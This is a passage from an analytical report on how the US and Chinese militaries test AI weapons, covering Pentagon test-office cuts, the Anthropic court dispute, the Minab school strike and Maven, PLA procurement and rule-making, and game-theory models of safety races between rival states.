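| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

Over the same year, the department wants its total research and testing budget to grow from $210 billion to $344 billion. The office's share would fall from about 16 cents in every $100 to about 3 cents. The largest cut is to live-fire testing, which has little to do with software and examines questions such as whether a vehicle's crew survives a hit. Funding for operational testing, which matters more for AI, would fall by a third.

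Congress has so far resisted the requested cut. It gave the office nearly as much for 2026 as the office had spent in 2025, and required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defense bill would also give the office the new duty of ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. The office would struggle to do that well with a third of its former budget.

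The cuts weaken independent review, which is the sign hardest for a program to fake. They do not prove that the department tests less, because the services run many trials themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes former senior officials who accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but feared the loss of independent review. According to the lawmakers' letter, by May 2026 the department had still not given Congress the analysis of the cuts' effects that Congress had required.

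### What the public record shows about AI

GAO's staffing figures cover all weapons, so they cannot show how well the department tests AI in particular. GAO's October 2026 report on responsible AI found unclear responsibilities and too few staff, but it gives no failure rates for any AI system.

The testing office's annual reports were the obvious place to look for such results, but the lawmakers said the department had removed all the unclassified ones from the office's website by 31 July 2026. They pointed out that the law requires an unclassified version whenever the office classifies or restricts a report. The removed reports had already been public for years, and an enemy could easily have kept copies, so removing them may not hide American weaknesses, if that was the department's aim.

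The public can learn little from the senior review under Directive 3000.09, because officials have declined to disclose which weapons have gone through it. If the department announced that the reviewers had rejected even one unnamed weapon, that would be better evidence of rigor than another statement of principles.

The court record of the department's dispute with Anthropic provides firmer evidence that the department tests some of its AI before use. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that US defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and outside cloud companies test a new Claude model's security and behavior before the department approves it for operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare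 its answers with those of people and with a baseline. For this account, the order relies on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. It gives no results or pass marks.

### Anthropic's warning about its own product

Anthropic's contracts never allowed the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department told the company to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

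Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly on grounds of rights and to autonomous weapons largely on grounds of reliability. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that select and engage targets with no person in the loop (Amodei, 2026). He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making AI reliable enough but that the department had not accepted.

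The Pentagon's public reply was about who should decide how the military uses Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth wrote on social media that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic’s models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize veto power over military operations. Neither he nor Trump disputed in those posts that the models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and at a meeting three days earlier Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable".

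Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred it from supplying the department's national security systems. Michael's supporting memorandum raised reliability, but he was worried about the supplier. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during operations, that the model might degrade as the company introduced new data, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The evidence in court contradicted much of this. Claude does not change after the department deploys it, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The company cannot see the military's prompts either, so it cannot notice failures in the field unless the department reports them.

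The courts have split. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would. Neither ruling settles whether Claude could run an autonomous weapon reliably.

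The department has a reasonable argument for refusing Anthropic's terms. A ban on a whole type of use would cover even a system that had passed every test, and the department would need the company's consent to lift it when the models improved. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Exceptions would have made the ban more flexible, but a commander could hardly rely on a weapon if using it required calling the supplier first. Anthropic also gave no error rates in its statement, and it benefits commercially from a reputation for caution.

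Still, when a supplier warns that a product is unfit for a job, the customer would normally ask for the evidence and test the product for that job. The 2020 reliability principle requires such testing for each defined use. The department may have done this in secret, or may never have planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon. But it chose to make the final judgment about reliability itself while shrinking the office that would check that judgment independently.

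The punishment could also make suppliers less candid. An engineer at another AI company might now hesitate to say publicly that a model is not ready for combat. The effect may be limited, because the department objected to Anthropic's contract terms and its comments to the press. A company that accepts "any lawful use" can presumably still warn the department in private.

### Maven and the school in Minab

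On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, a US airstrike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The cause of the strike is much less certain than the death toll.

The most detailed allegations come from a Bloomberg investigation in September. The Ukrainian outlet Focus (2026) lists Bloomberg's findings as outdated data, old satellite imagery and the use of the Maven Smart System, and reports that at least 123 children were killed. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school as a target. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described press reports in which US officials also blamed too much reliance on AI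 and a failure to heed warnings. These are journalists' accounts of what officials told them, and no published official finding confirms them.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

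The Pentagon's findings could resolve much of this, but it has not released them. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were demanding the findings (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to Newsweek.

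Bloomberg's account and Palantir's denial could both be true. If an intelligence database still listed the school as a military site, Maven might have processed the entry as its engineers intended and recommended the school as a target. Palantir could then say that the software had worked, but the department could not reasonably call the whole targeting system reliable, because that system includes the data. A reliable system would at least warn officers when its imagery was too old to trust.

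Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That would satisfy a requirement for human control, but it would not have protected the school if the officer saw the same outdated information the machine used. An officer needs a recent image or a second source to catch such an error, and time to check it. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers would have shared that work, but at this pace even an error rate of one in 200 would mean five wrong targets in a day.

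Opening an investigation is a sign that the US military practices its principles, since a military indifferent to errors might not have investigated. Withholding the results makes it a weaker sign. The Pentagon could publish a summary stating whether the data, the software or the officers failed, and leave out any parts of the report that may reveal how the United States gathers intelligence. Without such a summary, neither Congress nor the allies now using their own version of Maven can tell what needs fixing.

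### Can troops in the field do the testing?

The cuts and the withheld findings make the US record weaker than its principles suggest, unless something other than formal testing can make systems reliable. Hegseth thinks much of that reliability can come from troops. When he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes his plan to link operators directly with engineers and entrepreneurs, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

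This argument has merit because a test range cannot reproduce everything an enemy will do, and a two-year trial may test a drone against jamming that the enemy has since abandoned. Use in the field also produces far more data. It takes about 3,000 flights without a failure to show that a drone fails less than once in 1,000 flights. If 300 units each flew a drone once a day, they would complete that many flights in ten days, under real conditions.

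But the drone's software would have to stay the same for those ten days. If engineers updated it every week in response to complaints, each version would make only 2,100 flights. The engineers could combine the results only if they knew that the updates had not introduced new faults, which they would also have to test.

Feedback also reveals some faults much better than others. When jamming makes a drone crash, its operator knows at once and complains. When the recognizer described earlier flags a tractor as a tank, the operator learns of the mistake only if somebody looks closely at the vehicle. Nobody may ever learn about the five military vehicles it misses. A drone improved only through such complaints could become very good at staying in the air without getting better at choosing targets.

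When errors are rare and very harmful, the first useful feedback may be a disaster like the one in Minab. Fast fielding therefore suits a cheap reconnaissance drone better than software that proposes targets across a country. A military could give troops early versions of the drone while holding the targeting software to stricter tests.

GAO's auditors also want faster development, but by involving testers early and testing repeatedly as the design changes. In December 2025 they found that the department's test policies for most major weapons spending largely failed to reflect these methods. By August 2026 the department had addressed none of their 13 recommendations, according to the lawmakers' letter. When Hegseth ended the testing office's contractor support, its staff also lost access for about two months to a contractor-managed central store of test data. The military needs such records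 even more if it intends to learn quickly from failures.

It is too early to know whether the new command will keep such records. Its planning team, Project Agincourt, reports directly to Hegseth and must propose a commander to Trump by 7 January 2027. Vincent lists other deadlines from the team's November memorandum, covering guidance to the force, robotics careers and talks with Congress about purchasing powers, but none for testing. The command's approved mission is both to build unmanned systems quickly and cheaply and to lead their use, so its officers will have reasons to judge their own drones generously. Someone outside the command will need to see the failure records. If those records showed fewer wrong targets per thousand flights with each new version, Hegseth would have good evidence for his approach that he could show Congress in secret.

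## What can outsiders see of Chinese practice?

Outsiders can check the PLA for very few of the six signs of good practice. They have no Chinese equivalent of GAO's audits or of the court record in the Anthropic case, so they rely on procurement notices, short announcements of new rules, military displays and arms sales. That evidence is weakly positive on two of the signs and negative on one, and there is none on the other three.

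| Sign | What is public about the PLA | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff for testing | Regulations on testing since 2022 and some purchases of test equipment, but no budget or staff figures | Weakly positive |
| Delaying or canceling a system that fails | No named AI system | Missing |
| Reporting incidents | No incident reports, though officers have reasons to hide bad news | Missing |
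| Limits on use in the field | A strike system whose maker leaves the command to fire to a person | Weakly positive |
| Independent review | No account of who can overrule a program's own testers | Missing |
| Published results | Laboratory results, but none for an AI weapon in service | Negative |

### What the PLA asks its suppliers for

Procurement notices are the best of this evidence because the PLA writes them for Chinese companies, which need accurate information to bid. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), one of several CSET studies of AI-related notices, found 343 AI contracts awarded between April and November 2020, or 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts in that period. Of these, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles and 63 for intelligence and surveillance, but only 14 were for recognizing targets.

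A few of the contracts were for testing. The PLA's Academy of Military Science ordered a platform that tests computer code automatically, and a state-owned space company placed two orders, worth $800,000 each, for automatic test equipment for satellites. A code-testing platform checks for programming mistakes, but it might not detect that a recognizer trained without examples of snow fails in winter. The total spent on testing is unknown, because CSET sorted the contracts into seven uses and testing was not one of them.

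*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards with a stated value totaled $535.5 million. The goods included test and evaluation technology, but the study does not report how much of it the PLA bought. Award notices are also a poor source of information about safety requirements, because they contain fewer technical details than the PLA's original requests.

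In a request for proposals, the PLA describes what it wants before it chooses a supplier. Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 such requests from the same two years, and some set demanding standards. The PLA wanted "high reliability" communications for a battlefield network, face recognition that resists attempts to fool it, and cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. It also wanted software that could find camouflaged soldiers and algorithms that could counteract jamming, both of which call for robustness.

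The camera requirement is more precise than anything in the US, NATO or Chinese principles, but it is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a camera met it, testers would need about 30 million independent trials without an error. A computer could run that many comparisons on stored photographs, but testers could not run that many trials with people walking past a camera in field conditions such as rain.

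None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues quote is for AI that explains its reasoning or lets a person override it, though some are for displays of network traffic to help human operators notice problems. The lack of any request for an override is less worrying here than it would be in a sample of weapons contracts. The study left out most robots and autonomous vehicles, for which an override matters most, and the researchers found no major weapons systems among the documents. They also had no access to classified requests.

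Many of the requests gave suppliers only three to six months. The PLA may be rushing, or it may be buying cheap prototypes to find out what works before it fields anything. Probasco and colleagues favor the second explanation, partly because the sums were small. Buying prototypes for that purpose is a kind of testing, but the researchers have no data on how the products performed or whether the PLA adopted them.

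The same uncertainty applies to newer purchases. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes PLA purchases of tools built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reports that some pilot projects have begun. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Even if true, it shows only that the system is fast, and a planner would also need to know how often its assessments are right.

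### Rules that outsiders cannot read

In 2020 Kania knew of no public PLA policy on testing. Xi Jinping later signed regulations on testing and assessing military equipment, which took effect on 10 February 2022. CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022) describes them as the "fundamental rule" for this work and reports that they have 56 articles in 11 chapters, but quotes none of them. Grevatt (2022) writes in Janes that the rules were meant to improve the capability of Chinese-made equipment.

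China later announced other rules in the same form. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment procurement contracts* (2022) announced 35 articles of interim rules on supervising contracts. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) announced regulations with 49 articles, whose subjects included quality control, acceptance procedures and safety. Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez had the same difficulty with another set of rules, reporting in *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations* that "very few details" had emerged.

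These orders are weak evidence that the PLA takes testing seriously. A military indifferent to quality would have less reason to write 56 articles on the subject, though it might write them and not enforce them. The announcements do not mention AI, a test range for uncrewed weapons or a standard for judging recognition software. Most of the Chinese experts who complained about missing test standards wrote between 2020 and 2022, so the regulations may since have dealt with some of their complaints. But in its November 2025 white paper, China still wrote of the "necessity to establish" a quality control system for military AI. Its general rules on equipment quality were already in force, so officials may have thought that AI needed something more.

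One PLA unit published detailed rules for choosing which companies would develop test instruments in 2022. *中国人民解放军某部关于2022年度测试仪器研制项目评审工作规范* ("Review rules for test-instrument projects") required companies to leave their names out of the material for the first round of review, and barred those on a list of seriously dishonest suppliers. Companies that had delivered certain earlier projects late went on a "gray list", and reviewers were to prefer an equally good bid from a company not on it. The rules are not specific to AI, but they show the PLA paying for better test equipment and trying to prevent favoritism in choosing suppliers. The penalty for lateness could tempt a company to deliver an instrument before it works properly.

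PLA researchers do publish laboratory results. CSET cites papers by PLA units and defense engineers whose programs recognized targets, many of them stationary objects in overhead images, with more than 80% accuracy. If that meant finding 80% of military vehicles and wrongly flagging 20% of civilian ones, such a program would make 80 correct flags and 1,980 wrong ones on the roads of the district described earlier, too many errors for any officer to use it there. The papers date from around 2020, though, and laboratory results are weak evidence of what the PLA has since put into service.

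### Who fires in the displays?

China's military parade in September 2025 focused on uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes a March 2026 broadcast by the state network CCTV about a drone swarm called Atlas. One launcher can release 48 drones, and one command system can coordinate 96. State media have also shown large groups of ground robots carrying guns or grenade launchers, and said the robots could support fighting in cities.

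ISW's account does not specify who would approve the swarm's targets. If all 96 drones were armed and reached their targets within five minutes, a single operator approving each attack would have about three seconds per drone. The PLA could assign more operators, let one person approve a whole group of targets, or leave the choice to the machines, and television footage would not show which it had done.

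The clearest statement about a human role comes from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. During a PLA exercise, its Intelligent Precision Strike System sent out drones, used their data to track targets, planned strikes and passed firing information to weapons. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* reports that, according to Norinco's promotional video, the system did almost all of this autonomously, except for giving the commands to fire.

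This is modest evidence of restraint. Norinco was trying to impress buyers with automation, so it had little commercial reason to invent a human step. But the video does not show how long the person has to decide or what is on the screen. An officer who receives a finished strike plan built on 194 flags, 99 of them wrong, can give the command to fire without seeing the errors. The human step may also be a setting that the PLA could change, as with the US drones that can complete a mission alone but still need an operator's approval.

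Reuters found two dozen patents and tenders for drones that could recognize and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. It also found a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but could not tell whether anyone had filled it. State media had earlier published pictures of armed robot dogs in drills. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarizes an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research into lethal drone swarms for urban warfare, which would strike with minimal human oversight. This research makes it harder to trust official promises of human control, but it is only research, and a military might study such swarms to defend against them.

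Outsiders can easily mistake automation for autonomy because, as Kania points out, nobody can tell how autonomous a weapon is from its appearance. ISW cites a March 2026 news report that China had turned more than 200 outdated J-6 fighters into single-use attack drones flown by autopilot. If the autopilot only flies the jet to coordinates chosen by an officer, it does not select a target, so the jet would not count as an autonomous weapon under US policy. It might count if it also had software that searched for ships on arrival.

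Displays also leave out failures. A broadcaster can film ten launches and show the best one, and Defense One's account of the Norinco exercise mentions no missed target or grounded drone. According to ISW, AI-enabled swarms have not been widely used in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, so combat elsewhere offers little evidence that 96 drones would keep coordinating under heavy jamming. A March article in the *PLA Daily* predicted that advances in AI would overcome that problem. The prediction may be right, but the PLA has not published a test to support it.

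### What exported drones reveal

Arms makers have to tell foreign customers what a weapon can do, so exports reveal some things that the PLA keeps secret. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said that Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including targeted strikes. Kania thinks Esper probably meant a product made by Ziyan. A month earlier, Chinese diplomats at the UN had called for a binding agreement on fully autonomous lethal weapons "to prevent automated killing by machines".

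The two statements are probably compatible, because China's definition of a banned weapon was so narrow that the drones would likely have fallen outside it. "Full autonomy" may also have been a sales pitch for a drone that flew itself but left a person to choose the target. If the claim was accurate, it shows that at least one Chinese company would sell such a weapon and that the government had not stopped it from advertising. It does not show that the PLA would use one, since a government may let companies sell equipment that its own forces would reject, or keep the most capable version for them.

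The ASN-301 is better evidence because outsiders know more about the design behind it. CSET describes this Chinese drone as a reverse-engineered copy of the Harpy, Israel's autonomous radar-hunting drone. If the copy works the same way, Chinese industry has built a weapon that selects its own targets. However, hunting radars is much easier than telling tanks from tractors, because a weapon can find a radar by its transmissions. The ASN-301 therefore reveals little about whether the PLA would trust a machine to choose among vehicles on a road.

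Exports could also provide evidence about reliability. Kania reports that the maker of the CH-4, an armed drone, opened factories for it in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, and CSET found CH-4s among the equipment in Chinese military contracts. A foreign air force's records of crashes and lost links would therefore be evidence about a drone that Chinese buyers also use, and Beijing could not easily suppress them. Researchers would have to allow for differences in maintenance and training, which also affect crash rates.

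### Silence, scandals and assurances

Chinese secrecy hides careful testing as well as careless testing, so the absence of a canceled Chinese AI weapon from the public record is almost no evidence that the PLA is reckless. The same silence from a more open military would be much stronger evidence. To use invented figures, suppose that in an open country 60% of careful militaries and 20% of careless ones would announce that a weapon had failed its tests. An observer who first thought the military equally likely to be careful or careless, and then heard no announcement, would become only 33% confident that it was careful. In a secretive country, the figures might be 2% and 1%, and silence would leave the observer's confidence at almost exactly 50%.

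Reports of corruption are harder to interpret. ISW counts over 100 officials expelled in Xi's purge of the PLA's senior leadership since 2022, and many of the cases involved corruption in buying equipment. In February 2026 the Asia Society reported that China had also expelled senior defense industry officials from its legislature. If inspectors took bribes to accept faulty equipment, some of the PLA's weapons are probably less reliable than its records suggest. The arrests could also make future inspectors more honest. Both effects are possible because cases brought in 2026 usually concern equipment that the PLA accepted years earlier.

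The charges matter more than the number of arrests, because taking a kickback on a working radar wastes money, whereas signing a false test certificate puts soldiers at risk. Some dismissals may have had nothing to do with equipment. ISW believes that Xi may have removed Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli because he doubted their loyalty.

The purges could also discourage honest reporting. ISW argues that any departure from high-level policy is now dangerous for a PLA officer, because prosecutors could treat it as disloyalty. The leadership has invested heavily in swarms, so an officer whose swarm failed in an exercise might blame the weather rather than report a fault in the technology. This is a plausible reason to distrust Chinese test reports, but ISW infers the risk from the political climate and cites no case of a concealed AI failure. The PLA's recent warning against fabricated training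 results suggests that its leaders know about false reporting more widely and want to stop it.

Official assurances deserve similar caution. Reuters notes that Chinese defense leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control, but they risk little by making that promise while outsiders cannot check it. Norinco's video is slightly better evidence than a diplomat's speech because it describes a particular product. Neither shows what the PLA would do if jamming cut off the person who is supposed to give the command to fire.

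### Disclosures that would change the assessment

The text of the 2022 testing regulations would be the most useful document China could release. Outsiders now have no evidence on whether review is independent. If the regulations require testers to report to someone outside the unit that wants the weapon, and let them block its acceptance, that would be evidence of independent review. If the same office buys the weapon, tests it and is responsible for delivering it on time, that would be evidence against it. China could publish the relevant articles without revealing how any weapon works.

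A single named AI system that the PLA had delayed after a failed test would also be stronger evidence than another promise, particularly if the leadership had already shown that system on parade. Accident reports with the locations and technical details removed would show whether units can admit failures without ending someone's career.

Outsiders could get some of the evidence without Beijing's help. CSET plans to study the PLA's requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which it left out of its 2026 report. If the PLA regularly required a way to stop the machine, a log of its decisions and trials under jamming, it would look much more serious about control than it does now. If the requests specified range, speed and payload in detail but never mentioned stopping, that would be the first substantial negative evidence from the PLA's own documents, although secret annexes might still contain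 those requirements.

Outsiders could learn from the manuals for exported drones whether a user can turn off the step in which a person approves an attack. If the manual for a model that the PLA also flies explained how to do so, whether official assurances about that drone held would depend entirely on the orders PLA units receive. A design that didn't let users remove the step would be stronger evidence of restraint, because the maker would have given up a feature that some customers want.

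## When does reliability become a shared interest between rivals?

Even if outsiders could confirm that the PLA tests its drones carefully, other countries might not welcome the news. China and the United States each want their own weapons to work, but this is a parallel interest. Each would have it whatever the other did, so it gives them nothing to negotiate about. Their interest is interdependent only if each also gains when the other's systems are reliable.

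Whether a country wants its rival's military AI to be reliable depends on what the system is for and whether the two are at war. Suppose Chinese and American patrol drones fly near each other over the South China Sea during a crisis. Neither government wants the other's drone to mistake a sharp turn for an attack and open fire, because that could start a war neither chose. Each also wants the other's warning software to distinguish a satellite launch from a missile launch. If war breaks out, each will want the other's attack drones to chase decoys and crash, but it should still hope the other's nuclear warning system works.

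### Two states that can test or rush

A small game separates these cases. Two states are each preparing to field an AI system, and each can either test it properly or rush it into service. Testing lowers a state's payoff by 3, through expense and delay, and raises it by *g* because the system works better. It also changes the rival's payoff by *s*, which is negative if the rival ends up worse off. If both rush, both get 0. If only one tests, it gets *g* − 3 and its rival gets *s*. If both test, each gets *g* + *s* − 3.

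| | Both test | Only one tests | Both rush | What happens without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 4, *s* = 2 | 3 each | 1 for the tester, 2 for the rival | 0 each | Both test |
| *g* = 2, *s* = 2 | 1 each | −1 for the tester, 2 for the rival | 0 each | Both rush |
| *g* = 2, *s* = −1 | −2 each | −1 for the tester, −1 for the rival | 0 each | Both rush |

When a state's own benefit from testing (*g*) is 4, testing leaves it 1 better off whatever its rival does, so both states test without an agreement. When *g* is 2, testing leaves a state 1 worse off whatever its rival does, so both rush instead. If each state also gains 2 from its rival's testing (*s* = 2), both would be 1 better off if they tested together, so an agreement would help. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the *PLA Daily* described in 2020. If the rival's testing instead harms each state by 1 (*s* = −1), testing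 together would leave each 2 worse off, and neither has a reason to agree to it.

An agreement to test is therefore useful only when *g* is less than 3 and *g* + *s* is more than 3. Two states that both value their own reliability very highly don't need one, because they will test anyway. Similar values can even leave both worse off. If *g* is 4 and *s* is −2, each tests for its own sake and ends up with −1, but each would have had 0 if neither had tested. Those states might want a treaty limiting the weapon, but not one making it more reliable.

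The first row fits systems whose failures mainly harm their owner, such as a drone that might attack its own side's troops. It also fits the controls on a country's nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch could bring retaliation. The second row fits patrol drones in disputed waters, and may also fit the final tests of warning software. A state will test such software for its own protection, but finding the rarest false alarms is expensive, and part of the benefit goes to the country it might have attacked by mistake. The third row fits weapons built for a war between the two states, such as attack drones that keep navigating under jamming.

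One program can belong in more than one row. Suppose the recognizer described earlier scans the roads of the district, which belongs to the rival, and the attacker strikes every vehicle it flags. If testing helped engineers raise the share of military vehicles found from 95% to 99%, the rival would lose 4 more of them. If testing helped engineers halve the rate of wrong flags, about 50 of the rival's civilian vehicles would be spared, although the attacker would also have more missiles left for other targets. The two states might therefore agree to test for wrong flags, but they are unlikely to agree to test for missed military vehicles.

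Most drones could serve in both a crisis and a war. Suppose the rival's reliability benefits a state by 2 in a crisis and harms it by 4 in a war, and that *p* is the chance of war during the drone's years of service. Then *s* is 2(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 2 − 6*p*. With *g* at 2, an agreement benefits each state only if *s* is more than 1, so the chance of war must be below one in six. At a 10% chance, each state gains 0.4 from testing together. At 25%, each loses 0.5, even though *s* is still positive and so each would still prefer the other's drones to be reliable. States that expect to fight will therefore turn down agreements that would make a crisis safer.

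### Promises and fears

States in the second row have a reason to agree but also a reason to cheat, since a state that rushes while its rival tests gets 2 instead of 1. They might still keep the agreement if they expect to field new systems for years and cheating would end it. If the rival notices at once, a state that cheats gains 1 and then loses 1 in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the threshold rises to 71%. Secrecy about testing, such as the PLA's, therefore makes an agreement harder to sustain.

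In these three cases, a state's choice does not depend on what it expects its rival to do. *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, warns of a different danger, that countries might rush out poorly tested systems because they fear others will deploy first, and so make that fear come true. Horowitz later presented the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon.

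A small change to the first row produces this result. Suppose a state that tests alone loses another 2 because it fields its weapons second, while the rival that rushed gains an extra 0.5. Each state now prefers to test if the other tests (3 against 2.5) and to rush if the other rushes (0 against −1). Neither would want to cheat on an agreement to test, so credible reassurance would be enough for both to keep it. But exaggerated reports of the rival's haste could lead both to rush. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related complaint about the AI industry, arguing that talk of a "purported AI arms race" has lowered the safety standards for military uses of AI.

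The remedy depends on why the United States and China might rush to deploy military AI. If each would rush only because it fears the other will, publishing evidence of testing could solve much of the problem. If each would gain by rushing whatever the other did, they would need some way to detect cheating.

### What models of technology races add

In the game, *g* and *s* are given, but two published models of technology races derive the pressure to cut corners from the race itself. In the first, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its level of precaution is the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI doesn't work safely, there is a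 disaster.

A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the other teams, where *e* is their enmity toward the winner. At an enmity of 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its precaution by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the level of precaution. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in *n* that the team would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at a precaution of *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, where the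 largest possible gap in capability equals the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

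Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger, while extra teams usually increase it. Not knowing how close the rivals are turns out to be safest, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is a reason for caution about publishing how close a program is to success. It applies less to publishing how a military tests its systems, which a state could do without revealing its progress.

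The model's enmity term, *e*, might also explain the sign of *s*. A losing team's expected payoff is (1 − *e*) times the winner's precaution, so the team benefits from its rivals' caution only if *e* is below 1, and gains nothing from it at exactly 1. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Those values would correspond to a negative *s*, which is common in war, when a state is often glad to see its enemy's weapon fail.

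Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) presents a model closer to a weapons program. Two states gradually move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. Once it reaches the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win the race. It is also more likely to cause a disaster until the state reaches the third level, where the technology is safe. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's by *e*, which is between 0 and 1.

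*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a closer race is less dangerous when enmity is high and the state that is behind is still fairly capable. While behind, that state may gamble on technology it barely understands, because that is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

The model's other main result, which is relevant to sharing safety methods, is that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead. If each use of the most capable version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can settle on waiting, and deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. Below about 17%, both deploy the most capable version at once. Under the model's equations,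 research that cut this risk from 25% to 15% would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 16%.

Safety research is more likely to reduce risk when rival states are very hostile, because they are then more likely to be using the technology already, despite its dangers. By this reasoning, better methods for checking targeting software should reduce risk, since the US military and its allies already use such software. A modest improvement in the safety of fully autonomous attack drones might increase risk if fear of mistakes is keeping militaries from fielding them. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the danger substantially.

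The paper's main results also hold when an accident harms mainly the state that deployed the technology. The pressure of a race can therefore outweigh each rival's own interest in safety. As an example of such harm, the paper cites more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during World War II, when the US military was rapidly changing its aircraft.

Both models assume a finish line and a single winner, which fits a decisive new weapon better than it fits most military AI. A better patrol drone brings a modest lead that the rival may close within a year, so there is less to gain by cutting corners. The models are more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the danger than for estimating how large it is.

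### The case for helping a rival

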